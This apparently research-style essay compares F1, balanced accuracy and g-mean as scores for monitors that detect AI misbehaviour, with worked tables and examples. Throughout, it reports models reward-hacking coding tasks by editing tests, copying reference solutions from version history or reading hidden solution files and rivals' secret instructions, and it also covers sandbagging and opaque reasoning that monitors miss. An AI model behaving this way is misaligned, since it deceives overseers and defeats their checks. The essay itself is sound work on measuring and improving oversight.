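| Score to maximise | Flag if the likelihood ratio is above | Flag if the probability of misbehaviour is above |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | r | 0.5 |
| Balanced accuracy | 1 | π |
| G-mean | TPR/TNR | TP / (TP + TN) |
| F1 | r·F1* / (2 − F1*) | F1*/2 |

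The g-mean row follows from a general theorem in *Online Classification with Complex Metrics* (Yan, Koyejo and colleagues, 2016), which covers any smooth score that improves with more true positives and more true negatives. *Binary Classification with Karmic, Threshold-Quasi-Concave Metrics* (Yan, Koyejo and colleagues, 2018) credits the rule for balanced accuracy to Menon and colleagues. All these rules assume that a higher rating always means a higher likelihood ratio. If it doesn't, the best set of transcripts to flag may not be those above a single threshold.

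For g-mean and F1, the right-hand side of the rule depends on the monitor's results at the best threshold, so a developer can't use the rule to calculate that threshold in advance. In practice, they can easily find it by sorting the labelled transcripts by rating and calculating the score at each possible threshold.

### The same monitor tuned in different ways

Suppose that a monitor's ratings are normally distributed for both clean transcripts and transcripts with misbehaviour, with the same spread and with averages two standard deviations apart. The likelihood ratio is 1 halfway between the averages. At that threshold, the monitor catches 84% of misbehaviour and wrongly flags 16% of clean transcripts. TPR and TNR are equal there, so TPR/TNR is also 1 and the same threshold maximises g-mean. This threshold does not change with prevalence.

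The threshold that maximises F1 moves a long way.

| Prevalence | Best F1 | Flag if probability is above | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 98% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 88% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 62% | 5% |
| 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 32% | 0.7% |
| 0.001 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 13% | 0.1% |

The threshold for F1 is more lenient than the threshold for balanced accuracy when misbehaviour is common, and much stricter when misbehaviour is rare. The two thresholds are equal at a prevalence of about 0.41.

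At a prevalence of 0.01, 10,000 transcripts include 100 with misbehaviour. At the threshold that maximises balanced accuracy or g-mean, the monitor catches 84 of them and raises about 1,570 false alarms. At the threshold that maximises F1, it catches 32 and raises about 67 false alarms. Moving from the F1 threshold to the other one therefore adds, on average, about 29 false alarms for each additional catch. At this prevalence, maximising balanced accuracy amounts to treating a missed case as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and maximising F1 to treating it as about 5 times as bad. Either ratio could be right or wrong, depending on how much harm each kind of error actually does.

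Tuning a monitor for F1 doesn't necessarily make it strict, because the chosen threshold depends on how common misbehaviour is in the tuning data. If half of those transcripts contain misbehaviour, the best threshold for F1 has a TPR of 88% and an FPR of 20%. On a system that misbehaves 1% of the time, that threshold would give an F1 of 0.08, a quarter of what the monitor could reach with the best threshold for that system. Tuning for balanced accuracy instead would give a higher F1 there, 0.10.

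### Where balanced accuracy and g-mean give different thresholds

The thresholds for balanced accuracy and g-mean are the same in the normal example because it is symmetric. *Instance Selection Improves Geometric Mean Accuracy* (Kuncheva, Arnaiz-González and colleagues, 2018) gives a simple case where they differ. Positives are spread evenly between 0 and 9, and negatives between 3 and 10. Low values are the suspicious ones here, so the classifier labels everything below a cut-off as positive.

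Below 3 there are only positives, so flagging that region causes no false alarms. Between 3 and 9 the likelihood ratio is (1/9)/(1/7) = 7/9, which is less than 1, so the best cut-off for balanced accuracy is 3. The best cut-off for g-mean is 5, where TPR is 5/9 and TNR is 5/7, so TPR/TNR equals the likelihood ratio of 7/9, as the rule requires. Moving the cut-off from 3 to 5 raises g-mean from 0.58 to 0.63 and lowers balanced accuracy from 0.67 to 0.63. The classifier then catches 56% of the positives instead of 33%, but wrongly flags 29% of the negatives instead of none.

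Kuncheva and colleagues chose that example to make a mathematical point, and the difference can be much smaller. In a second example, where negatives outnumber positives by eight to one and the classes overlap in a less artificial way, the boundary that maximises accuracy has a g-mean of 0.64. The boundary where the likelihood ratio is 1 has a g-mean of 0.83. A classifier that the researchers selected directly for its g-mean reached 0.83 too, ahead only in the fourth digit. (Their main text gives 0.41 and 0.70 for the first two, which appear to be the squares of the values in the figure caption.)

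Medical statisticians face the same choice when they set the cut-off for a blood test. They can maximise Youden's J or the product of sensitivity and specificity, which Liu proposed under the name "concordance probability". *Impact of Methodological Assumptions and Covariates on the Cutoff Estimation* (Ghosal, 2025) describes both methods. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* (Hassanzad and Hajian-Tilaki, 2024), a review, finds that they give quite similar cut-offs for normal distributions with equal spread but may disagree when the distributions are skewed. In the review's data on inflammatory bowel disease, the two cut-offs were consistent for two of the three blood markers. A language model's suspicion ratings could easily be skewed, for instance if most clean transcripts get a rating of exactly 0, so monitor developers have reason to check both cut-offs.

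### A weaker monitor gets a lower F1 threshold

If each of the two kinds of error has a fixed weight, the best rule is to flag every transcript whose probability of misbehaviour exceeds some constant. The best thresholds for F1, balanced accuracy and g-mean can instead change from batch to batch, as Lipton and colleagues show for F1. For example, if a transcript has a 10% probability of misbehaviour and this is the highest in its batch, maximising F1 means flagging it. In a large batch where every other transcript has a probability of 50%, the best F1 is about 2/3 and the threshold is about 1/3, so the same transcript is not flagged.

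Balanced accuracy would give the same two verdicts, since its threshold is the prevalence, which is below 10% in the first batch and close to 50% in the second. The F1 threshold also depends on how good the monitor is. It is half of F1*, so a worse monitor, which has a lower F1*, has a lower threshold.

If the two averages in the normal example are one standard deviation apart instead of two, the monitor's best F1 at a prevalence of 0.01 falls from 0.32 to 0.09, and the probability at which it should flag a transcript falls from 0.16 to 0.05. Out of 10,000 transcripts, 100 of which contain misbehaviour, the better monitor flags about 99 and catches 32 of the 100, while the worse one flags about 200 and catches 14.

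In the extreme case, a monitor with no information maximises its F1 by flagging every transcript. The threshold rule gives the same result, because the monitor assigns every transcript the probability π, and half of its best F1 is π/(1 + π), which is less than π.

Lipton and colleagues studied this problem in a system that tags biomedical articles with terms from a list of 26,853, most of them rare. With thresholds that maximise the average F1 over all terms, the system starts to assign a rare term frequently when it loses the information it needs to predict that term. A monitor with a separate F1 threshold for each of many kinds of misbehaviour would likewise raise the most false alarms about the kinds it cannot detect.

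## Why leave the rate of misbehaviour out of a monitor's score?

The main argument for g-mean over F1 is that a monitor's score should not depend on how often the AI system misbehaves. That rate is a fact about the system, while how well a monitor can tell when the system has misbehaved depends on the system and the monitor together. F1 mixes the two, so a low F1 can mean that the monitor works badly or just that the system rarely misbehaves.

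### Monitorability and alignment

OpenAI defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about the behaviour of an agent, the AI system under observation. A better monitor can improve monitorability, as can an agent whose reasoning is easier to follow. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways in which an agent's reasoning can fail to support monitoring. The relevant information can be missing, or it can be present in a form the monitor doesn't understand. Missing information is not always a problem. If an agent skips the step 2 × 2 = 4 while multiplying two long numbers, a monitor that knows the answer can still follow the working.

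None of this depends on how often the agent misbehaves. The property being monitored doesn't have to be misbehaviour. OpenAI also tests whether monitors can tell that a model relied on a particular hint, and a model's reasoning isn't opaque just because it seldom needed the hint.

An agent can misbehave often or rarely, and openly or opaquely. In the table below, agents that misbehave often do so in half of their transcripts, and agents that misbehave rarely do so in 1%. The monitor catches 95% of open misbehaviour and 20% of opaque misbehaviour, and it wrongly flags 5% of clean transcripts from every agent.

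| Agent misbehaves | Missed per 10,000 transcripts | F1 | G-mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often, openly | 250 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Often, opaquely | 4,000 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Rarely, openly | 5 | 0.28 | 0.95 |
| Rarely, opaquely | 80 | 0.07 | 0.44 |

F1 is higher for the worst agent, which misbehaves often and opaquely (0.32), than for the best, which misbehaves rarely and openly (0.28). G-mean separates the open agents from the opaque ones regardless of how often they misbehave. According to the blog post *CoT monitorability*, a score should do this, because an agent that constantly misbehaves is still very monitorable if it writes out its plans in plain text, and one that almost never misbehaves is poorly monitorable if it is opaque when it does.

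### Five models and one monitor

In the post's main example, five models attempt an impossible coding task. The same monitor checks all five and has a TPR and TNR of 0.99 on each, but the models hack the task at very different rates.

| Model | Hacking rate | F1 | G-mean | Missed hacks per 1,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 9 |
| B | 50% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 5 |
| C | 20% | 0.98 | 0.99 | 2 |
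| D | 5% | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| E | 1% | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.1 |

*CoT monitorability* gives model E an F1 of 0.33, corrected here to 0.66, because a score of 0.33 would require a hacking rate of about 0.25%. The post's conclusion is still right. Model E hacks in 10 of every 1,000 transcripts, and the monitor catches nearly all of them, but it also flags about 10 of the 990 clean transcripts. Half of its flags are false alarms, which lowers F1. Someone who used F1 to measure monitorability would conclude that the best-behaved model is the hardest to monitor, although the monitor catches the same share of hacks in all five models.

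F1 differs by only 0.02 between models A and C, so with a monitor this good the distortion matters only for models that rarely hack. The distortion is much larger with a weaker monitor. With the example monitor (TPR 0.80, TNR 0.90), F1 would fall from 0.88 for model A to 0.14 for model E.

The post argues that prevalence helps us decide whether to trust the agent, while TPR and TNR help us decide whether we can check on it. This replaces its author's earlier view that g-mean was inferior because it ignored prevalence, which is a property of the agent. The distinction seems right, but the post then describes TPR as showing whether to believe the monitor when it reports misbehaviour. Precision measures that, and it does depend on prevalence. Only half of the flags for model E are correct.

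The post says there is "nothing uniquely magical" about g-mean, and that any score that treats TPR and TNR symmetrically and leaves out prevalence would do. Balanced accuracy also fits that description.

### Comparing models, checkpoints and reasoning efforts

Prevalence becomes a problem when researchers use one monitor to compare several agents. OpenAI does this with different models, the same model at different reasoning efforts, and versions of a model saved at successive stages of training (checkpoints). Any of these differences could affect how often the agent misbehaves.

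Suppose that training cuts a model's hacking rate from 20% to 1% and leaves its reasoning as readable as before. The example monitor's F1 would fall from 0.73 to 0.14, as though training had made the chain of thought much harder to monitor. Among other things, OpenAI wanted to find out whether reinforcement learning (training by reward) has that effect. By OpenAI's own measure, the two training runs it examined did not materially reduce monitorability.

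G-mean can also mislead when misbehaviour is rare, though for a different reason. In OpenAI's sandbagging test, g-mean² seemed to drop late in one of the training runs. Guan and colleagues later traced the drop to noise: by then the model had almost stopped sandbagging, and most of the apparent cases were chance errors. The g-mean formula leaves out prevalence, but estimating TPR still requires some real misbehaviour to detect.

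### How often real models cheat

Published hacking rates vary almost as widely as 1% to 90%. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in two coding benchmarks to contradict the written instructions. A model can then pass only by cheating, for example by editing the tests or writing code that recognises them. On one set of impossible bug-fixing tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 50% and OpenAI's o3 49%. These three rates, though, are so close that prevalence would hardly affect an F1 comparison of the models.

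The rate of misbehaviour would affect even a comparison of GPT-5 with itself. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of another set of bug-fixing tasks but on only 2.9% of a set of algorithmic problems. On a further set of algorithmic problems, its rate fell from 92% to 1% when the researchers changed the prompt from loose to strict guidance. That drop covers the full difference in rate between models A and E in the example.

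Newer models differ just as much from one another. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) audited successful attempts at SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software engineering tasks. It counted the passed tasks on which a model had demonstrably cheated, often by finding the reference solution in the project's version history. The last column below shows the F1 that the example monitor would have on each model if its TPR and TNR stayed the same across models.

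| Model | Passed tasks with confirmed cheating | F1 of the example monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24% | 0.76 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73% | 0.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 11% | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 2% | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68% | 0.87 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 0 |

F1 would rise from 0.23 for GPT-5.1 Codex to 0.87 for GPT-5.6 Sol just because the newer model cheats about 35 times as often. It would fall from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 because the newer model cheats less. The g-mean would be 0.85 for every model except GPT-6 Astra, for which it is undefined because there are no positives from which to calculate a TPR.

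Luo and colleagues warn against reading these rates as fixed traits of the models. The test setups differed, including in ways that affect access to the version history, and Opus 4.7 had three attempts at each task while the others had one. The judges were also language models, so the rates could be too high or too low. They found no cheating by GPT-6 Astra in 96 tasks, but its true rate could still be as high as 3.9%, at 95% confidence.

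Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) avoided the need for a judge in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* by planting shortcuts in text games and having software record when a model used one. In games with a hidden file that contained the solution, rates ranged from 0% for GPT-5.4 and two other models to 56.3% for Grok 4.1 Fast. The order of the models depends on the shortcut. GLM-5.1 opened the solution file in 10% of runs, but in two-player games it read its opponent's secret instructions in 60%. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports a narrower range, from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), nearly every model tried to cheat, but the models differed in how often and to what extent.

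Researchers probably can't solve the problem by giving every model equally difficult tasks. Roth and colleagues found that cheating in their games generally became more common as tasks got harder, but Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on impossible versions of the easier tasks.

In some data sets, prevalence reflects how many transcripts of each kind the researchers collected, not how often any agent misbehaves. To test their monitors, Zhong and colleagues gathered 2,371 cheating transcripts and 2,300 ordinary passes for bug fixing, but 193 and 550 for algorithmic problems, so positives make up 51% of the first set and 26% of the second. The example monitor would have an F1 of 0.84 on the first mix and 0.77 on the second. According to Collot and colleagues, unequal mixes are hard to avoid because rare violations are expensive to find and discarding surplus clean examples wastes the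 money spent labelling them.

### Recovering the rate of misbehaviour

A score that leaves out prevalence doesn't stop anyone from working it out. The share of transcripts that a monitor flags, y, follows the formula used earlier to compare two judges:

y = TPR·π + FPR·(1 − π) = FPR + J·π

Here J is Youden's J, and solving for prevalence gives

π = (y − FPR) / J.

The example monitor flags 17% of transcripts. Subtracting its FPR of 10% leaves 7%, and dividing by its J of 0.70 gives the correct prevalence of 10%. If it flags 24% of another model's transcripts, that model misbehaves in 20% of them. The 7-point gap between the two flag rates is J times the true gap of 10 points.

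Dividing by J to correct the estimate also enlarges its random error. With 1,000 transcripts, the flagged share has a standard error of 1.2 percentage points, and the estimated prevalence has one of 1.7. Perfect labels would reduce the standard error to 0.95 points, so the example monitor needs about three times as many transcripts to match that precision.

When a system rarely misbehaves, a small mistake about the monitor's FPR can distort the estimated prevalence more than random error does. At a prevalence of 1%, the example monitor flags 10.7% of transcripts. Someone who believed its FPR was 9% instead of 10% would estimate the prevalence at 2.4%, more than twice the true figure. The correction also assumes that the monitor's TPR and FPR are the same on the new transcripts as on the labelled ones.

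Calculating the prevalence of misbehaviour from the flagged share requires both TPR and TNR, so a paper that publishes only g-mean² loses information. A g-mean² of 0.72 and a flagged share of 17% could mean a TPR of 0.72, a TNR of 1 and a prevalence of 24%, or a TPR of 0.87, a TNR of 0.83 and no misbehaviour. Publishing F1 instead wouldn't solve this, since F1 and the flagged share don't determine the prevalence either.

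*ProgramBench* (2026) asks models to rebuild programs from scratch. When models had internet access, a panel of nine language-model judges flagged cheating on 20–36% of tasks for the three stronger models. The researchers considered the detection unreliable and blocked internet access by default. The true rates of cheating depend on the panel's error rates. If those were the same as the example monitor's, the true range would be 14–37%.

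### Risk depends on both

Anyone deciding whether to deploy a model needs to consider prevalence, because the share of transcripts with undetected misbehaviour is π(1 − TPR). For the example monitor, this is 0.10 × 0.20, or 2%. Of the four agents above, the one that misbehaves often but openly has undetected misbehaviour in 2.5% of its transcripts, compared with 0.8% for the one that misbehaves rarely but opaquely. If every case is equally harmful, the agent that is easier to monitor therefore does about three times as much undetected harm.

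Neither G-mean nor F1 shows how much misbehaviour goes undetected. F1 is 0.95 for the agent with more undetected misbehaviour and 0.07 for the agent with less. Reporting prevalence along with TPR and TNR solves this, because readers can then calculate the undetected share.

Reporting only the share of transcripts with undetected misbehaviour is not enough, because prevalence in a test may be a poor guide to prevalence in use. GPT-5's misbehaviour rate rose from 1% to 92% with a looser prompt. With that change, the undetected share would rise from 0.05% to 4.6% for a monitor with a TPR of 0.95, and from 0.8% to 74% for one with a TPR of 0.20. Both monitors look acceptable when the rate is 1%, and only the TPR shows how much worse the second could get.

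Scores that multiply prevalence by a monitor's flag rate can also be hard to interpret. In *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions. Their measure of escaped misbehaviour is the share of answers that changed to the cued one, multiplied by the share of outputs the monitor didn't flag. Their measure of over-sensitivity is the share of answers that stayed the same, multiplied by the share of outputs the monitor did flag. Escapes were low and over-sensitivity was much higher, at 54.7% for the model Qwen3-14B.

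Part of that contrast comes from the models rather than the monitor. On average only about 20–27% of answers changed to the cued one, so the escape measure couldn't have gone much above that even if the monitor had flagged nothing. The over-sensitivity measure has a higher ceiling because more answers stayed the same. (The monitor does seem to have been too sensitive on Qwen3-14B, since it must have flagged more than half of the outputs.)

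These products also appear to use the overall flag rate, not the rate within each class. In the running example, the escape measure would then be 0.10 × 0.83, or 8.3%, although the monitor misses misbehaviour in only 2% of transcripts. Yang and colleagues would need the flag rate among the changed answers to get the true figure.

### Which scores researchers use

OpenAI has done the most to spread g-mean². In April 2026, it released code for calculating the score and most of its test data, and said it would include monitorability results in the system cards (safety documents) of future frontier reasoning models. It also added results to the existing cards for o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

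Several papers have adopted the score from OpenAI's work. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* reports it for comparison with OpenAI's findings and also gives TPR and TNR separately. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* uses the same version with two TNRs. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) keeps only the TNR for runs with an intervention and adds a second score with a more cautious estimate of TPR. Scores labelled g-mean² are therefore not always comparable between papers.

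In *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values influence their answers, both TNRs were close to 1 for every model, so nearly all the differences in g-mean² came from the TPR. Readers could tell from the separate rates, but not from the combined score alone, that the monitor hardly ever raised false alarms.

Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues, who built nine tasks for methods that analyse chains of thought, prefer g-mean² to F1 for reasons other than prevalence. They object that F1 ignores true negatives and doesn't treat the two classes symmetrically. In one task, predicting whether a model is about to stop reasoning, half of the examples are positives. One of their monitors answered yes every time, which gave it an F1 of 0.67 and a g-mean² of 0. They also report the area under the ROC curve, because g-mean² depends on the choice of threshold.

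Some researchers use neither score. Zhong and colleagues report the share of cheating transcripts each monitor flags and the share of ordinary passes it flags. They treat the second number as an upper limit on the FPR, because most of the flagged passes they checked by hand were real cheating. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports accuracy, recall and precision for each class, and its own monitorability scores. F1 is still common in the closely related work on language-model judges, where Collot and colleagues list it among the widely used scores and Ivanova and colleagues call it the "more traditional" choice.

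## Why multiply the two rates instead of averaging them?

G-mean and balanced accuracy both depend only on TPR and TNR, so prevalence is no reason to prefer g-mean. They differ when a monitor does well on one class and badly on the other, because a high rate can make up for a low one more easily in an average than in a product.

### Pairs of transcripts

Suppose we pick one positive and one negative transcript at random, and the monitor judges each separately. There are four possible outcomes.

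| Positive | Negative | Result | Probability | Example monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Not flagged | Right on both | TPR × TNR | 0.72 |
| Flagged | Flagged | Same answer | TPR × (1 − TNR) | 0.08 |
| Not flagged | Not flagged | Same answer | (1 − TPR) × TNR | 0.18 |
| Not flagged | Flagged | Wrong on both | (1 − TPR) × (1 − TNR) | 0.02 |

G-mean² is the first of these probabilities, the chance that the monitor is right on both transcripts. Balanced accuracy is the average share of the two answers that are right. When the monitor gives the same answer to both transcripts, exactly one answer is right, so

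balanced accuracy = P(right on both) + ½ P(same answer).

To check this, put in the probabilities from the table:

TPR·TNR + ½ [TPR − TPR·TNR + TNR − TPR·TNR] = (TPR + TNR) / 2.

For the example monitor, this is 0.72 + 0.13 = 0.85. Grunau and Linn (2018), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, give a similar formula for Youden's J. It is the probability of being right on both minus the probability of being wrong on both, which here is 0.72 − 0.02 = 0.70.

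The same pairs appear in the definition of the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which Baygin and colleagues write as the share of pairs in which the positive gets the higher rating, with ties counting one half. If a monitor only answers yes or no, every pair with the same answer is a tie, and its AUC equals its balanced accuracy. If ties counted as zero, the AUC would equal G-mean². The choice between averaging and multiplying the two rates therefore depends on whether a monitor should get half credit or no credit when it gives both transcripts the same answer.

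Another way to write the difference is

g-mean² = (balanced accuracy)² − ((TPR − TNR) / 2)².

G-mean equals balanced accuracy when the two rates are equal, and is lower when they differ. The penalty depends on the size of the gap and is the same whichever rate is lower.

### Where the two scores disagree

| TPR, TNR | Right on both (g-mean²) | Same answer | Wrong on both | Balanced accuracy | G-mean |
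|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00, 0.00 (always flags) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.50, 0.50 (coin toss) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.99, 0.60 | 0.594 | 0.402 | 0.004 | 0.795 | 0.771 |
| 0.78, 0.78 | 0.608 | 0.343 | 0.048 | 0.780 | 0.780 |
| 0.64, 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 0.80, 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

A monitor that flags everything scores 0.5 on balanced accuracy and 0 on g-mean, as does one that flags nothing. The 0.5 is the score that guessing gets on balanced accuracy. Youden's J ranks monitors exactly as balanced accuracy does, but guessing scores 0 on it, and so do both of these monitors. The common argument for multiplying the rates, that it gives these monitors no credit, is therefore weaker than it looks.

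The monitors with rates of (0.99, 0.60) and (0.78, 0.78) are a better test, since both are clearly useful. Balanced accuracy is higher for the first, and g-mean is higher for the second. The first monitor's TPR is 21 points higher and its TNR is 18 points lower, so it has the higher average. But g-mean depends on the ratios between the monitors' rates. The first monitor's TPR is 27% higher than the second's, while the second's TNR is 30% higher than the first's, so the second has the higher product.

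The second monitor is right on both transcripts slightly more often than the first, but it is wrong on both about twelve times as often (4.8% of pairs compared with 0.4%). G-mean² treats a pair with one wrong answer the same as a pair with two. Balanced accuracy distinguishes them, which matters to someone who cares about the number of errors.

With 100 positives and 900 negatives, the first monitor misses 1 case of misbehaviour and raises 360 false alarms, and the second misses 22 and raises 198. Neither score can show which result is better without a judgement about how harmful each kind of error is. According to *New patient-oriented summary measure of net total gain in certainty* (Linn and Grunau, 2006), J is a fair one-number summary of a medical test when a false alarm for a healthy person does about as much harm as a missed case for a sick one. The comparison is not fixed under g-mean,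 because one point of TNR is worth TPR/TNR points of TPR, which is 1.65 points for the first monitor and 1 point for the second.

### Monitors that answered yes almost every time

Lopsided monitors occur in practice. Ivanova and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 part of a chain of thought from the model Qwen3-32B and asked whether Qwen would stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). To find the correct answer, they ran Qwen 50 times from the same point. The answer was yes if Qwen stopped after 20 to 60 tokens in at least 45 runs, and no if it continued for more than 200 tokens in at least 45 runs. They discarded all other cases.

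Half of the test cases were positives, but GPT-5.2 answered yes 97% of the time when given only a description of the task, and 100% of the time when also given a few labelled examples. The researchers tried several prompts and couldn't remove the bias. The task was solvable, since small classifiers trained on Qwen's internal activations had AUCs above 0.90, even when their training data came from other kinds of problem.

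We can estimate each score for the first monitor from the 97% figure. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, its TPR must be at least 0.94 and its TNR at most 0.06.

| Score | Possible range for the monitor that answered yes 97% of the time |
|---|---|
| F1 | 0.64 to 0.68 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.47 to 0.53 |
| G-mean² | 0 to 0.06 |

The F1 looks respectable even though the monitor is close to useless. Ivanova and colleagues' reasons for preferring g-mean² to F1 apply just as well to balanced accuracy, which also uses true negatives and treats the classes equally. Balanced accuracy would have shown that this monitor was little or no better than guessing. The advantage of g-mean² here is that a score of 0.06 is obviously poor, whereas a reader has to know that a balanced accuracy of 0.53 is close to chance.

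They also tested versions of the monitor that rated cases from 0 to 100, with a threshold tuned on separate data. When the tuning data came from the same kind of problem as the test, these monitors answered yes in 67–76% of cases. Their AUCs of 0.60–0.62 show some ability to distinguish the cases. With thresholds tuned on a different kind of problem, they answered yes in 93% of cases.

### What guessing scores

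A monitor that flags a random share p of transcripts has a TPR of p and a TNR of 1 − p. The average of the two rates (balanced accuracy) is always 0.5, but their product (g-mean²) is p(1 − p), which changes with p.

| Share flagged at random | G-mean² | G-mean | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 or 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

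Opitz notes that with n classes, guessing always gives an average recall of 1/n. The geometric mean of the recalls is at most 1/n under guessing, and it reaches 1/n only if the guesser chooses every class equally often.

Ivanova and colleagues shade the part of their charts where g-mean² is under 0.25 and label it "below-chance performance", but a monitor can score below 0.25 and still be better than guessing. For example, a monitor that catches a fifth of all misbehaviour and never raises a false alarm has a g-mean² of 0.20, lower than a coin toss's 0.25, but a balanced accuracy of 0.60, higher than a coin toss's 0.50. A score above 0.25 does show that a monitor is better than guessing, because two rates whose product exceeds 0.25 must add up to more than 1.

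This matters for chain-of-thought monitoring, where some monitors seldom flag anything. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, the monitor left unflagged 97–99.8% of the runs without a nudge. The paper attributes the low g-mean² in two of its settings to a low TPR, because signs of the nudge's influence were rarely detectable in the chain of thought. A monitor like this misses many cases, but its flags are not random.

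Chance can be much higher than 0.25 in studies that estimate TPR from an intervention. *Value Leakage* gives the formula as min(1, raw TPR / q), where raw TPR is the share of relevant answers that the monitor flags and q is the smallest share that the intervention could have caused. A monitor that flags a share p at random therefore scores

min(1, p/q) × (1 − p).

In the earlier example of a cue that raised the rate of an answer from 20% to 60%, q is two thirds and flagging by coin toss scores 0.375. If a cue raises the rate from 40% to 50% instead, q is only 0.2, and a monitor that flags one transcript in five at random gets the maximum TPR score and 0.80 overall. A high g-mean² is therefore weak evidence when the intervention had a small effect, unless the monitor flags far more of the affected answers than of the negatives. *Value Leakage* reports the raw TPR, q and both TNRs, so readers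 can check this. Its TNRs are close to 1, so random flagging can't account for much of its monitor's score.

### Ties and zeros

G-mean is the same for monitors with (TPR, TNR) of (0.64, 1.00) and (0.80, 0.80). With 100 positives and 900 negatives, the first catches 64 cases of misbehaviour with no false alarms, and the second catches 80 with 180 false alarms. Most people would prefer one to the other. But any single score will tie some very different monitors. Balanced accuracy, which averages the two rates, ties (0.60, 1.00) with (0.80, 0.80).

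A more specific weakness of a product is that one zero factor makes the whole product zero, even if that factor was estimated from very little data. In one part of the study on implicit influence, the nudge was present and the model's behaviour didn't change in only 15 runs. The monitor flagged all 15, so the measured TNR for that group was 0, with a 95% confidence interval reaching up to 20.4%, and the g-mean² would also have been 0. The paper gives no score for this case, and notes that using the corresponding TNR from another part of the experiment would give a score of 0.82. If the score had been the average of TPR and the mean of the two TNRs, those 15 runs could have lowered it by at most 0.25.

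The paper also combines its two TNRs with a geometric mean, but separating easy negatives from hard ones does more than multiplying to keep the easy ones from inflating the score. In the earlier example with 800 easy and 100 hard negatives, separating them and taking the ordinary average of the two TNRs lowers the score from 0.72 to 0.58. Using the geometric mean instead lowers it only slightly further, to 0.55.

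### Averaging over several tests

G-mean and g-mean² can rank monitors differently when researchers average them over several tests, as most monitorability studies do. Suppose we compare two models on two tasks.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X, g-mean² | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| Model Y, g-mean² | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Model X, g-mean | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Model Y, g-mean | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

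X looks more monitorable by average g-mean², and Y by average g-mean. Squaring makes differences at the top of the scale larger relative to those at the bottom. Raising g-mean from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17 to g-mean², while raising it from 0.2 to 0.3 adds only 0.05. The average of g-mean² equals the square of the average g-mean plus the variance of g-mean across tasks. For X, this is 0.49 + 0.04. Averaging g-mean² therefore gives an advantage to models with uneven results across tasks, which is odd for a score meant to penalise unevenness between the two classes.

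However, the average of g-mean² across tasks is still the probability that the monitor is right on both members of a random pair from a randomly chosen task. The average g-mean has no comparable interpretation.

The order of multiplying and averaging across tasks also matters. If a monitor flags everything in one task and nothing in another, its average g-mean² is 0, but multiplying its average TPR by its average TNR gives 0.25. Balanced accuracy is the same whether the rates are averaged across tasks first or last.

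Papers average g-mean² over different things. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* averages it over questions. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* typically averages over tasks within a category such as mathematics and then over categories, so a task counts for more if its category contains few others. Ivanova and colleagues found that the classifiers that weren't language models had a higher average g-mean² than all the language-model monitors, but they warn that this average covers only seven tasks. When averages are close, taking the square root of each score before averaging could change their order, which is worth checking.

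### The case for balanced accuracy

Collot and colleagues want a score that doesn't change with prevalence, doesn't depend on which class counts as positive, and reflects how well a judge recognises both classes. Balanced accuracy and g-mean both meet these conditions, but balanced accuracy better suits their purpose, which is to compare how often different models misbehave. The measured difference between two models is the true difference multiplied by J, which is TPR + TNR − 1, so it depends on the sum of the rates rather than their product. A true difference of 10 points appears as 5.9 points with the monitor at (0.99, 0.60) and as 5.6 with the one at (0.78, 0.78). The second monitor has the higher g-mean even though it preserves less of the difference.

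They also recommend balanced accuracy because it is easy to explain, standard software includes it, and it equals ordinary accuracy when the two classes are the same size. These advantages are modest, but g-mean has no obvious comparable ones.

The case for g-mean is stronger when someone needs a monitor to work on both classes and doesn't accept that a very good TPR makes up for a poor TNR. That requirement is reasonable, but it is a choice about what to value and doesn't follow from wanting a score that is independent of prevalence.

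### The Matthews correlation coefficient

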